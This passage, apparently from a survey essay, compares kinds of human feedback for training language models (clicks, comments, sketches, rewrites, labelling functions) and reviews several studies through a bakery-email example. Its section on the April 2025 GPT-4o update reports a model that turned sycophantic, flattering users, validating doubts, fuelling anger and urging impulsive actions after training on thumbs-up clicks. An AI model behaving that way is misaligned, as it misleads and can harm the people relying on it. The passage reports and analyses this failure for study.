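Here $p_1$ is the probability the model gave to the first token, $p_2$ the probability it gave to the second token given the first, and so on. In the policy-gradient update, the same number $R - b$ multiplies every term in this sum. If the stiff letter scores below average, training makes "Dear" and "acknowledge receipt" less likely, but it also makes "order" and "collection time" less likely, which Ruth needs. Working out which parts of an output are responsible for its score is called the credit assignment problem.

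Enough scored drafts would partly solve the problem. "Order" appears in good and bad drafts alike, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel, while "acknowledge receipt" appears mostly in drafts the owner dislikes, so its probability falls. But this takes many drafts, and the owner has commented on only one.

Some algorithms try to divide the credit more finely. Proximal policy optimisation, which Lambert describes as one of the methods that made RLHF popular, trains an extra model to predict the final score from each point in the text. If the prediction drops just after "We acknowledge receipt", the algorithm assigns more of the blame to those tokens. But the extra model learns from the same final scores, so it also needs many of them.

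A single score is harder to learn from when the output is long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 56 methods for assigning credit in language models. It describes equal credit for every token as crude but workable for shorter outputs, which should include most emails. But a model's reasoning on a hard competition problem can exceed 30,000 tokens, and systems that use tools over many turns can produce several hundred thousand. With equal credit, one wrong action near the start gets the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it. A comment such as "you looked up the wrong customer" would point almost directly to the mistake, and some newer methods use comments to adjust the credit given to individual tokens.

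### Why developers still like simple labels

Despite these limits, developers have good reasons to ask for clicks. The obvious one is low cost. Another is that people can judge things they can't define. Lambert describes preference data as a substitute for the loss function nobody knows how to write. The bakery owner can pick the warmer of two drafts even though she couldn't write a formula for warmth.

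Simple labels can also be compared. A developer can count thumbs up and down from a thousand people, or track the share that are thumbs up from week to week. Comments like "too stiff", "too long" and "who is Ruth?" can't be averaged. Someone could count how many mention stiffness, but only by turning the comments into labels.

Averaging can make unreliable judges reliable. Suppose eleven people each decide whether a draft contains a mistake, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

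$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{11-k} \approx 0.92$$

So eleven mediocre judges together are right about 92% of the time, and more judges would do better still.

The word "independently" matters a great deal here. If the same 30% of drafts fool all eleven, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one judge alone. For cases in between, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that $n$ correlated judges are worth:

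$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models acting as judges, which made the panel worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 test items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. This matters because developers may be tempted to add more reward models and other automatic graders in place of people.

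People also share biases. Xing shows that a consistent liking for a familiar format fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the reward model learns it as if it were quality. Collecting more votes then only measures the bias more precisely. Averaging also assumes the judges are trying to answer the same question. Eleven strangers voting on the letter to Ruth might well prefer "Dear Mrs Carter", because they haven't known her for eleven years.

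### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this kind of bias on a very large scale when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

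OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weights on these signals shape how the finished model behaves. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. Using the clicks was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

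More clicks would not have helped. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, more than enough to average out individual mistakes, but averaging would not remove a liking for agreement that many of them shared. The clicks also recorded how people felt about an answer as they read it. OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

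It is uncertain how much of the damage came from the thumbs data. The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. OpenAI said user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, but it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. But if a liking for agreement had distorted the thumbs in training, it would also distort them in the test, so the test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI's automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

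Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned in ordinary language that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. That remark had no target or magnitude and didn't identify any particular answer, and OpenAI released the update because the numbers were positive. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. Its quickest remedy also used ordinary language. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that go into the model's input ahead of the user's message. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release because of testers' judgements, even when the user tests look good.

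## Experiments that measure both human effort and model improvement

To find out which kind of feedback improves a model most for the time people spend giving it, researchers have to time people as they give each kind and then train models on the results. Knowing that clicks take little effort and that comments give developers more information is not enough. Few studies measure both effort and model improvement. Koppol and colleagues, for example, measured effort in detail but trained no models.

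### Four ways to correct a video description

The most direct comparison is *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, University of Florida, 2026). Participants checked one-sentence descriptions of short video clips. For example, a description might read "Person carries bags of books up the stairs" when the person in the clip is carrying paper towels. Half of the descriptions were correct, a quarter contained one error, 15% contained two, and 10% were wrong throughout. Each participant used only one of four feedback methods and had 30 minutes to check up to 100 clips.

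| Method | What the participant does |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | Answers "no" |
| Marking errors | Selects the words "bags of books" |
| Correcting errors | Replaces "bags of books" with "paper towels" |
| Free text | Writes "Person carries paper towels up the stairs" |

The team recruited 149 people, who took part for extra credit and had a median age of 20. It excluded 13 whose feedback scored below 60% on average, which left 136.

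Three coders scored the feedback by hand. They split each description into components, such as the person, the action, the object and the place, and counted how many the participant had handled correctly:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta(c_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, and $\delta(c_i)$ is 1 if the participant rightly kept, corrected or removed component $c_i$ and 0 otherwise. This scale favours the richer formats, because a yes/no answer could score only 0 or 1, while people who corrected errors or wrote free text could score above 1 by adding accurate details.

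Yes/no answers were the quickest, followed by marking errors. Correcting and free text took longer still, with no significant difference between them overall. Free text scored significantly higher for quality than each of the other methods, but in the final quarter of the clips its quality fell below that of marking and correcting. By then participants were also writing free text faster than others were making word-by-word corrections.

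Shahriari and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom. Time pressure may also have contributed, since participants had 30 minutes for 100 clips, or 18 seconds for each, including the time to watch it. Marking and correcting probably held up better because they draw attention to individual words. The participants also had no stake in the model, so they had little reason to keep writing carefully. The bakery owner does have a stake, and she would comment on only a few drafts a day.

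### What the feedback did for two models

Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to fine-tune two vision-language models, which take video and text as input. Each model had to decide whether a description matched its clip. The team trained on 80 of the clips, used 10 to check progress and tested on another 10.

The team also tried to get the benefits of free text from the quicker formats. They had Llama 3, a language model, rewrite each description to reflect a participant's answer, marks or corrections, then trained more models on the rewritten descriptions.

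| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Same, after rewriting | Video-LLaVA | Same, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | | 40% | |
| Yes/no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Marked errors | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Corrected errors | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | | 75% | |

Free text gave the best results of the four original formats, but yes/no answers produced most of the same gain. Yes/no answers raised the first model's accuracy by 40 points and the second's by 25, while free text raised them by 50 and 35. Marking errors took people longer than answering yes or no and left the second model less accurate. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that people disagreed about which words were wrong, which would have made the marks noisier.

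The table compares the formats per clip rather than per minute of people's time. In the time it takes to write explanations for 80 clips, people could answer yes or no about many more. Shahriari and colleagues acknowledge that many reliable yes/no answers might be more useful than fewer, inconsistent explanations, but they didn't test this.

Rewriting worked for corrections because the participant had already supplied the missing fact. Llama 3 only had to put "paper towels" into the sentence. With a bare "no", it had to guess what was wrong. The person might have been carrying a suitcase, or going down the stairs. Llama 3 hadn't seen the video, so it produced plausible sentences that were often false. Information theory puts a limit on what such rewriting can achieve:

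$$I(V;S \mid D) \le I(V;A \mid D) \le 1 \text{ bit}$$

Here $V$ is what happens in the video, $D$ is the description, $A$ is the participant's yes/no answer, and $S$ is the sentence Llama 3 writes from $D$ and $A$. The left-hand side is the information that $S$ adds about the video for someone who already has $D$. The sentence can't add more than the answer did, however long it is, and it adds less if Llama 3 leaves out the "no".

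The same would happen with a thumbs-down on the email to Ruth. A language model could expand it into "This email is too long", which reads well but misstates the owner's objection. If the owner replaced "Dear Mrs Carter" with "Hi Ruth", the model could safely write that the owner wants a first-name greeting in this email.

### Problems with the test

There is serious doubt about what these accuracy figures measure, because the models seem to have received a participant's feedback during the test. Shahriari and colleagues define every instance of the task as a video, a description and a piece of human feedback. Their standard prompt has a place for the feedback, as do the sample prompts they use to illustrate the models' answers, and they describe no test without it.

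If so, a model could do well without using the video. In the yes/no condition, the prompt includes the user's judgment that the description is incorrect, followed by a question about whether it is accurate. The model only has to repeat the user's answer. With free text, it can compare the two sentences and detect that "paper towels" has replaced "bags of books". High accuracy would then partly show that the model had learned to read feedback. It wouldn't show that the model could check a new video that nobody had reviewed, which is what a developer would want from a model update.

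The percentages are consistent with this reading. One answer for each of ten clips can only give a multiple of 10%, but the unrounded figure for corrections on the first model is 83.6%, so the team must have combined more than ten answers. They may have paired each clip with feedback from several participants or averaged over repeated runs. Guessing should get about half the answers right if the test had the same mix of descriptions as the study, so the score of 26% suggests that Llama 3's invented sentences misled the model.

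Ten test clips are also very few, even with several answers for each. If a model gets 8 of 10 right, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 49% to 94%. On the first model, yes/no and free text differ by a single clip. Free text ranked first among the original formats with both models, but both were probably tested on the same ten clips, so the second result adds little confirmation.

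The timing results, from 136 people, are much more reliable than the accuracy results. The experiment provides good evidence that people's free text gets worse within half an hour, but only weak evidence that free text is the best training data.

### Designers and generated screens

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), a study at Apple, fixed the time people spent instead of the number of items they reviewed. The researchers recruited 21 professional designers to review app screens that a language model had produced by writing web code. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four feedback formats, in random order.

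To rank, designers picked the better of two screens. To comment, they typed a list of criticisms. To sketch, they drew a box or point on the screen and attached a comment to it. To revise, they edited the screen directly in Sketch, a design program. Designers estimated that tasks like revising took up 33% of their working time, compared with 9% for tasks like ranking.

The training method needed pairs of screens with one labelled as better, so all four formats had to be turned into comparisons. Rankings already had that form. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the screen's code to follow the designer's advice, and the team labelled the new version as better. For revisions, the team labelled the designer's version as better than the original. Six of the researchers then looked at a sample of pairs, without knowing which screen was labelled as better, and chose the screen they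 preferred in each pair.

| Format | Pairs collected | Average time per pair | Researchers agreed with the label | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% | Worst of the six models tested |
| Commenting | 152 | 87 seconds | 57.3% | No clear gain |
| Sketching | 181 | 73 seconds | 63.6% | Best |
| Revising | 64 | 3 minutes 27 seconds | 76.1% | Better than the original, behind sketching |

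To get from pairs to a better model, Wu and colleagues first trained a reward model with the loss

$$L = \max(0,\; s^- - s^+ + m)$$

where $s^+$ is its score for the preferred screen, $s^-$ is its score for the other one, and $m$ is a small margin. The loss reaches zero once the preferred screen leads by at least $m$. The code-writing model then produced 32 screens for each of about 11,600 descriptions, and training pushed it towards the screen the reward model scored highest. The reward model trained on only 181 sketches also improved two other code-writing models, and judges preferred one of those to GPT-5, a much larger model from OpenAI.

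Designers ranking screens were often choosing between two similar ones, because an automatic filter had already removed the worst. Revised pairs were easier to compare because they showed the same screen before and after a professional had fixed it. The 49.2% agreement on rankings is about what coin flips would produce, but it may reflect close calls more than careless designers. The same six researchers also judged the finished models, so their own taste may have led them to favour the formats they had agreed with earlier.

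A rough calculation shows how quality and quantity combine. If a label is right with probability $q$, it carries $1 - H(q)$ bits, where

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

If the researchers' choices are treated as correct, each pair carries 0.21 bits when it comes from a revision, 0.054 from a sketch, 0.015 from a comment and almost nothing from a ranking. Multiplying by the number of pairs gives about 13 bits for revising, 10 for sketching, 2 for commenting and 0.2 for ranking. These totals are consistent with which formats helped and which didn't, but not with the order of the top two.

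The figure for ranking is uncertain, however, because the researchers made only 695 choices in total, or about 170 per format if they divided them evenly. The true agreement for rankings could be 56%, in which case the 1,063 rankings would carry about 11 bits. Because people give rankings so quickly, rankings only have to be slightly better than chance to compete with the other formats.

### Why comments did well in one study and badly in the other

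"Free text" meant different things in the Florida and Apple studies. In the Florida study, people checking videos could write out the correct description, which is closer to the bakery owner's rewritten email than to her comment. Their task also had a right answer. In the Apple study, designers wrote remarks such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy", and a language model had to work out what to change. Wu and colleagues expect stronger models to turn such comments into better revisions, and the model they used, Qwen2.5-Coder, is now well behind the best available. The owner's comment, "Don't be so stiff", resembles the designers' remarks, so the poor result for commenting is more relevant to the bakery.

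*Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026), another study of generated websites, also found that written human feedback led to modest changes. This feedback contained the fewest criticisms of any source and generally produced the smallest revisions. One model added 365 lines of code after receiving criticisms inferred from how people used the sites, compared with 188 after written feedback, though more code doesn't necessarily make a better website.

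Pointing to the problem seems to help a great deal. Designers wrote shorter comments when sketching than when using the commenting format (42 characters on average instead of 87), but the boxes in their sketches showed the language model which part of the screen each comment was about. Designers also made more comments per screen when they could sketch.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people chose the better of two long answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and gave reasons. The language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version was paired with the previous one and marked as preferred.

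The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. People apparently spent most of that time reading the answers, which both methods required. Human judges then compared the resulting models. The model trained on rewrites earned an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head wins) of 1634, compared with 1465 for the model trained on plain choices. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the higher-rated model would win about 73% of direct comparisons.

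The rewrites supplied 1,303 training pairs and the plain choices only 277, but the difference in volume doesn't explain the result, because the rating was still 1620 with only 277 rewrite pairs. The evidence is limited, since four judges made 263 comparisons and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. CH-Wang and colleagues also used a small model, with 8 billion parameters. Still, the much richer feedback took hardly any extra time here.

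### Simulated feedback

People tire and make mistakes, so studies like these can't fully separate the value of a format from how well people use it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* used a program instead of people to generate 10,000 items of each of six feedback types for ten simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The program derived ratings and comparisons from the task's true reward, and demonstrations and corrections from models that had already learned the task.

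The other two types were "descriptions" and comparisons between them. A description here is a number rather than text, calculated by averaging the true rewards of a group of similar situations. In the bakery, the equivalent would be one score for all replies that greet a regular customer by surname.

Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally produced the best results, although demonstrations worked best on a swimming task. Other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons. When the researchers added random errors to the feedback, descriptions lost less of their value than ratings and comparisons. Averaging the reward models for all six types worked as well as the best single type on one task but no better than average on another.

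These results don't account for human effort. Ten thousand demonstrations counted the same as ten thousand ratings, and no person could supply the average true reward for thousands of groups of situations. According to the paper, collecting descriptions from real people would be difficult. The results show what an algorithm could learn if people answered well and the time they spent didn't matter.

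Even under those conditions, the best format depends on the task. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, where a supervisor halts a program that is doing badly. Each was the best single type in at least one of six environments. In one small grid world containing a trap, comparisons scored 78 and demonstrations 47, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is what training on the true reward achieves. In another, where rewards were rare, demonstrations scored 95 and comparisons 80. Combining all four types usually helped, but with the total number of feedback items held constant, a single informative type often did better than a mixture in the grid worlds.

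### Task, duration and volume

Feedback that takes longer to give doesn't always produce better models. Designers took seven times as long to give a comment as a ranking, with no clear improvement in the model. Sketches improved the model more than comments did and took less time.

The same feedback format can also take more effort in some tasks than in others. Koppol and colleagues' participants found it easy to demonstrate a landing with a keyboard, but demonstrating a task to a robot can mean moving its arm by hand. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who taught a robot by answering preference questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, while a separate group who guided a robot by hand rated it at 31.7.

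The interface can also change how much a model gains from the same amount of work. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested two ways of comparing a program's behaviour, each for 21 minutes. An interactive tool for comparing groups of behaviours led to an average reward of 1,043, while the standard method of choosing between two behaviours led to 648. The group tool did better in seven of ten sessions.

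The clearest evidence that volume matters comes from translation. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked ten people, mostly translation students, to improve machine translations from English into German by either marking the wrong words or correcting them. Correcting took about five times as long. For the markings, training maximised

$$\sum_t \delta_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

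where $y_t$ is one token of the translation, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\delta_t$ is $-0.5$ for marked tokens and $0.5$ for the rest. The marks thus handle part of the credit assignment problem, because training makes only the marked words less likely.

About a thousand marked sentences raised the model's score for overlap with reference translations from 23.9 to 24.6, as did about a thousand corrected sentences. Marking therefore achieved the same gain in a fraction of the time, even though people agreed much less about what to mark than about what to correct. This complicates Wu and colleagues' explanation that disagreement made rankings useless. But marking became more efficient than correcting only after about 5.5 hours of total annotation.

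When participants could choose a format for each sentence, they marked errors 61.9% of the time, but 60% of them said they generally preferred correcting. Many chose according to the type of error, since marking can't show that a word is missing.

The bakery owner will probably never spend 5.5 hours marking emails. If emails are like translation in this respect, she would do better to rewrite a few drafts than to mark the stiff words in many. She could also spend a second or two highlighting the stiff phrase before typing her comment.

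## Turning comments into labels and rewritten examples

A comment can become training data in two ways. If it gives a reason, software can turn the reason into a rule that labels many other examples. A language model can also use the comment to rewrite the output, and the developer can train on the rewrite. Either way, the person writes one sentence and software produces the training examples, though it may apply the sentence to cases the person never had in mind.

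### From a stated reason to a labelling function

In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock et al., 2018), people gave a reason with each label. In one task, they decided whether a news sentence implied that two people were married. Someone might answer yes because "her husband" appears within three words of the second person's name. The system turned each reason into a labelling function, which marks an example as positive or negative, or leaves it unlabelled. It then ran these functions on thousands of unlabelled sentences.

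A parser with about 200 grammar templates translated the explanations into programs. Because English is ambiguous, it produced a program for every reading it could find. Thirty explanations led to between 102 and 156 candidate programs, depending on the task, and only 10% to 23% of these were correct.

The next step removed bad candidates without needing any more labels. Suppose the bakery owner marks the letter to Ruth as stiff "because it contains 'acknowledge receipt' and the customer has ordered for over two years". A parser might produce four readings:

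- A draft is stiff if it contains the phrase and the customer has ordered for over two years.
- A draft is stiff if it contains the phrase, whoever the customer is.
- A draft is stiff if the customer's own message contains the phrase.
- Every draft is stiff.

The third reading fails on the owner's example, because Ruth never wrote "acknowledge receipt". The fourth is useless because it gives every draft the same label. Hancock and colleagues' filters would remove both, along with any function that duplicated another. When several readings of one explanation survived, the system kept the one that covered the fewest examples. This was meant to stop one explanation from having several near-identical votes, but here it would also stop the system from applying the owner's complaint to drafts involving new customers.

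Between 19 and 28 functions remained after filtering in each task, and 84% to 89% of them were correct. Filtering mattered much more than parsing. Removing the filters lowered the final classifier's average F1 score (which runs from 0 to 100 and drops with both missed cases and false alarms) from 46.6 to 31.2. A perfect parser, which the researchers simulated by hand, would have raised the score only from 46.6 to 46.8.

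### Combining rules that disagree

The surviving functions often disagree. A simple majority vote would count reliable and unreliable functions equally, so Hancock and colleagues weighted each function's vote by its estimated accuracy.

Suppose one function marks drafts as stiff if they contain certain formal phrases and as fine otherwise, and is right 80% of the time. Another marks drafts as fine if they open with a first name and as stiff otherwise, and is right 60% of the time. They disagree about a draft that begins "Hi Ruth, We acknowledge receipt of your order." If stiff and fine drafts are equally common and the functions make their errors independently, the probability that the first function is right is

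$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.32}{0.44} \approx 0.73$$

The numerator is the chance that the first function is right and the second is wrong, and the denominator is that chance plus the chance of the reverse. The draft goes into the training data with a label of 0.73 for "stiff" instead of 1, and the cross-entropy loss moves the classifier's prediction towards 0.73.

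The system can estimate accuracies like 80% and 60% without any correct labels, from how often the functions agree. These two would agree on $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$ of drafts. A third function that is right 70% of the time would agree with the first on 62% and with the second on 54%. Only one set of better-than-chance accuracies fits all three agreement rates. Hancock and colleagues used a more general version, which finds the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable. The estimates can be wrong if functions share a weakness. Two functions that depend on the same phrase will agree even when both are mistaken, so they will look more accurate than they are.

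The system then trained an ordinary classifier on the combined labels. This classifier could also learn from clues that nobody had mentioned. For example, when the task was to find chemicals that cause diseases, it learned to rely on the phrase "could produce a". On average, it scored 4.3 points higher than the weighted votes alone.

### How many labels the explanations replaced

| Task | F1 with 30 explanations | F1 with labels alone |
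|---|---|---|
| Married couples in news articles | 50.1 | 41.8 with 3,000 labels, 55.0 with 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 41.9 with 1,000 labels, 44.5 with 3,000 |
| Interactions between proteins | 47.3 | 46.8 with 150 labels, 51.0 with 300 |

Hancock and colleagues concluded that explanations reduced the number of inputs people had to give by a factor of 5 to more than 100. The paper's summary describes this as training classifiers 5 to 100 times faster, but 30 explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels, so the saving in time was about half as large. The comparison also leaves out the 773 to 2,796 labelled examples that both approaches used to tune their settings. With enough labels, training on labels alone did better in all three tasks.

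The protein task is the most relevant to non-experts, because the people who explained their labels knew the biology but had little programming experience. It also had the smallest saving. The explanations for the disease task were translations of existing code, so they show little about how people naturally explain themselves.

The size of the saving is now mainly of historical interest, because the classifiers were simple and a current language model could probably do these tasks reasonably well from a short description, with no labels. Language models have also replaced the grammar templates. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) uses code-writing models to produce the labelling functions and reports promising results compared with functions that people designed. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) adds functions that respond to the meaning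 of a text as well as to particular words. *DALL* (2026) lets people who want to control the rules themselves define labelling functions in a structured form, without writing code.

### From a comment to a better draft

Labelling functions could find every stiff email in the bakery's records, but they couldn't write a warmer one. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, had a language model do the rewriting. They call their method imitation learning from language feedback. For the bakery, it would work like this:

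1. The assistant drafts the letter to Ruth.
2. The owner types her comment.
3. A language model reads Ruth's message, the draft and the comment, and writes five new versions.
4. A language model chooses the version that best follows the comment.
5. The developer fine-tunes the assistant on Ruth's message paired with the chosen version.

The training example in the last step leaves out both the comment and the first draft, so the assistant learns to write the better reply from Ruth's message alone. The loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, where $x$ is her message and $y^*$ is the chosen version. The comment was unusable on its own because it gave the assistant no reply to imitate, and the chosen version provides one.

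To choose among the rewrites, Scheurer and colleagues asked a model whether each one incorporated the feedback, and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

They averaged this score over five wordings of the question and kept the rewrite with the highest average.

The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. Paid annotators described the most important fault in each summary in their own words. Other people then compared the rewrites with the original summaries.

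| Rewrite | Better than the first summary | Fixed the fault in the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the comment, picked at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the comment, picked by the model | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The comment clearly helped, but much of the improvement came from just asking for a better summary, without any comment. Even the chosen rewrites often missed the comment's main point. Summaries that people wrote from scratch, without seeing the comment, avoided the fault 74% of the time. The model also wasn't very good at choosing among rewrites. In a separate test, its choice beat a random rewrite 56% of the time, while choosing the longest rewrite did so 65% of the time.

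After fine-tuning on 5,000 chosen rewrites, the model's summaries beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on human-written summaries gave 28.9%, and fine-tuning on the first summaries, before rewriting, gave 27.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the lead over human-written examples could be due to chance. The rewrites may have been easier to learn from because they were closer to what the model was already likely to write.

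Comparisons were still very useful. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between two summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 outputs. This beat every model that was only fine-tuned, including the one trained on rewrites, though generating 64 summaries each time takes a lot of compute. Combining this method with fine-tuning on rewrites raised the win rate against human-written summaries to 50.8%, which suggests that the comments and the comparisons supplied different information.

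### What later methods changed

In 2023, rewriting needed a very large model. Scheurer and colleagues tested models on removing specific offensive words from a sentence. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got exactly the right result 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion. By 2026, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues) had shown that a model with 8 billion parameters could revise its answers well enough to learn from the revisions.

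Song and colleagues also made use of rewrites that went wrong. Scheurer and colleagues' method imitates the chosen rewrite and ignores the rest. In the newer method, the model writes an answer, receives a criticism and tries again, and a score determines how the second answer affects training:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y') - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

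This is the policy-gradient update for scores, except that it changes the probability of writing the second answer $y'$ without the comment, even though the model wrote $y'$ after reading it. Song and colleagues call this self-distillation because the model learns to write answers without the comment that it can already write after reading it.

The baseline $b$ is the average score of the first answers. Suppose three first drafts to Ruth score 1, 2 and 3, and after the owner's comment all three rewrites score 4. The baseline is 2, so each rewrite is 2 points above it, and training makes each rewrite more likely. If the baseline were the average of the rewrites instead, $R - b$ would be zero for each of them, and the model would learn nothing from the comment even though it improved every draft.

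Song and colleagues also trained the model to predict the criticism. The owner's comment can't serve as the reply to Ruth, so their method uses a separate prompt that asks for a critique of the draft. The comment is the right answer to that prompt, so the model can be trained on it with the ordinary loss for text.

| Task | Scores only | Self-distillation | Predicting the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
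| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing (LitBench, out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Self-distillation worked less well when the researchers replaced the criticism with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect, so the content of the criticism mattered. But a language model with 235 billion parameters wrote all the criticism, and the method still needs a score for every answer. The bakery owner's comment wouldn't provide that much criticism or any scores, so a model would have to produce the scores, perhaps by grading drafts against criteria taken from her comment.

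*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a model several drafts with their criticisms and has it combine the drafts' strengths in one reply. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* includes the comment in each training example and trains the model to produce the reply that received it. The model learns what kind of reply tends to receive what kind of comment, so even the stiff letter is useful as an example of a reply that gets called stiff. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained to respond to criticism may also learn to follow it when it is wrong.

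### When a comment spreads too far

Training on the rewrite could make the assistant warmer with first-time customers too. This is overgeneralisation, the problem Stephan and colleagues set out to prevent.

Their method starts with a language model, GPT-4, which lists categories of requests where the comment might matter. For each category it writes some requests that the comment covers and others that look similar but fall outside it. The method also takes unrelated requests from an existing dataset. At the bakery, the results might look like this:

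| Request | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|
| Ruth, a customer since 2015, orders two loaves | Prefer the warmer rewrite to the original reply |
| Someone who has never ordered before orders two loaves | Keep the original reply |
| The owner wants a recipe converted from grams to ounces | Keep the original reply |

For the requests inside the comment's scope, the model being trained writes a reply and then revises it to follow the comment. For the others, it writes a reply without seeing the comment, and that reply becomes the target. Training combines three losses:

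$$L = L_{\text{compare}}(\text{inside}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{imitate}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{imitate}}(\text{similar})$$

The first term is the loss from direct preference optimisation, with the revised reply as the preferred one. The other two are $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, with the model's own earlier replies as $y$. They rise if the model becomes less likely to give those replies, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their weights.

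The similar requests are essential because an assistant trained only on Ruth's order and the recipe question could fit both by being warm in every email. The new customer's order rules that out, provided the assistant can see how long each customer has been ordering. Without that information, the two orders would look alike, and training could not teach the assistant to answer them differently.

Stephan and colleagues tested the method with 100 comments. They wrote half themselves, and the other half came from GPT-4. The first score in the table below measures how much better the model followed a comment where it applied, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second measures how much the model's behaviour changed where the comment didn't apply, on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

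| Method | Followed the comment where it applied | Changed where it didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuning on rewrites | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Same, with examples from outside the scope | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Training on comparisons only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| Stephan and colleagues' full method | 0.563 | 0.150 |

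The paper's summary reports a 30% reduction in overgeneralisation, but the averages in the table show a drop of about 70%, from 0.503 with the comment in the prompt to 0.150. However, the model also followed the comment less well where it should have, and that score fell from 0.677 to 0.563.

Some overgeneralisation remained, and the test was fairly easy. GPT-4 wrote the test requests, both inside and near each comment's scope, in the same way as the training requests, and it also judged most of the replies. Real customers' emails would probably be less tidy. The method also depends on GPT-4 guessing the scope correctly. If it puts a reminder about Ruth's unpaid bill under "people we've known for years", the assistant will learn to be chatty about debts, even if the owner would never want that.

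The owner will also have more than one comment. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate set of parameter changes for each comment and tried adding two together. In ten pairs, the model followed both comments almost as well as it had followed each alone. They didn't test larger combinations.

### Do newer models judge scope better?

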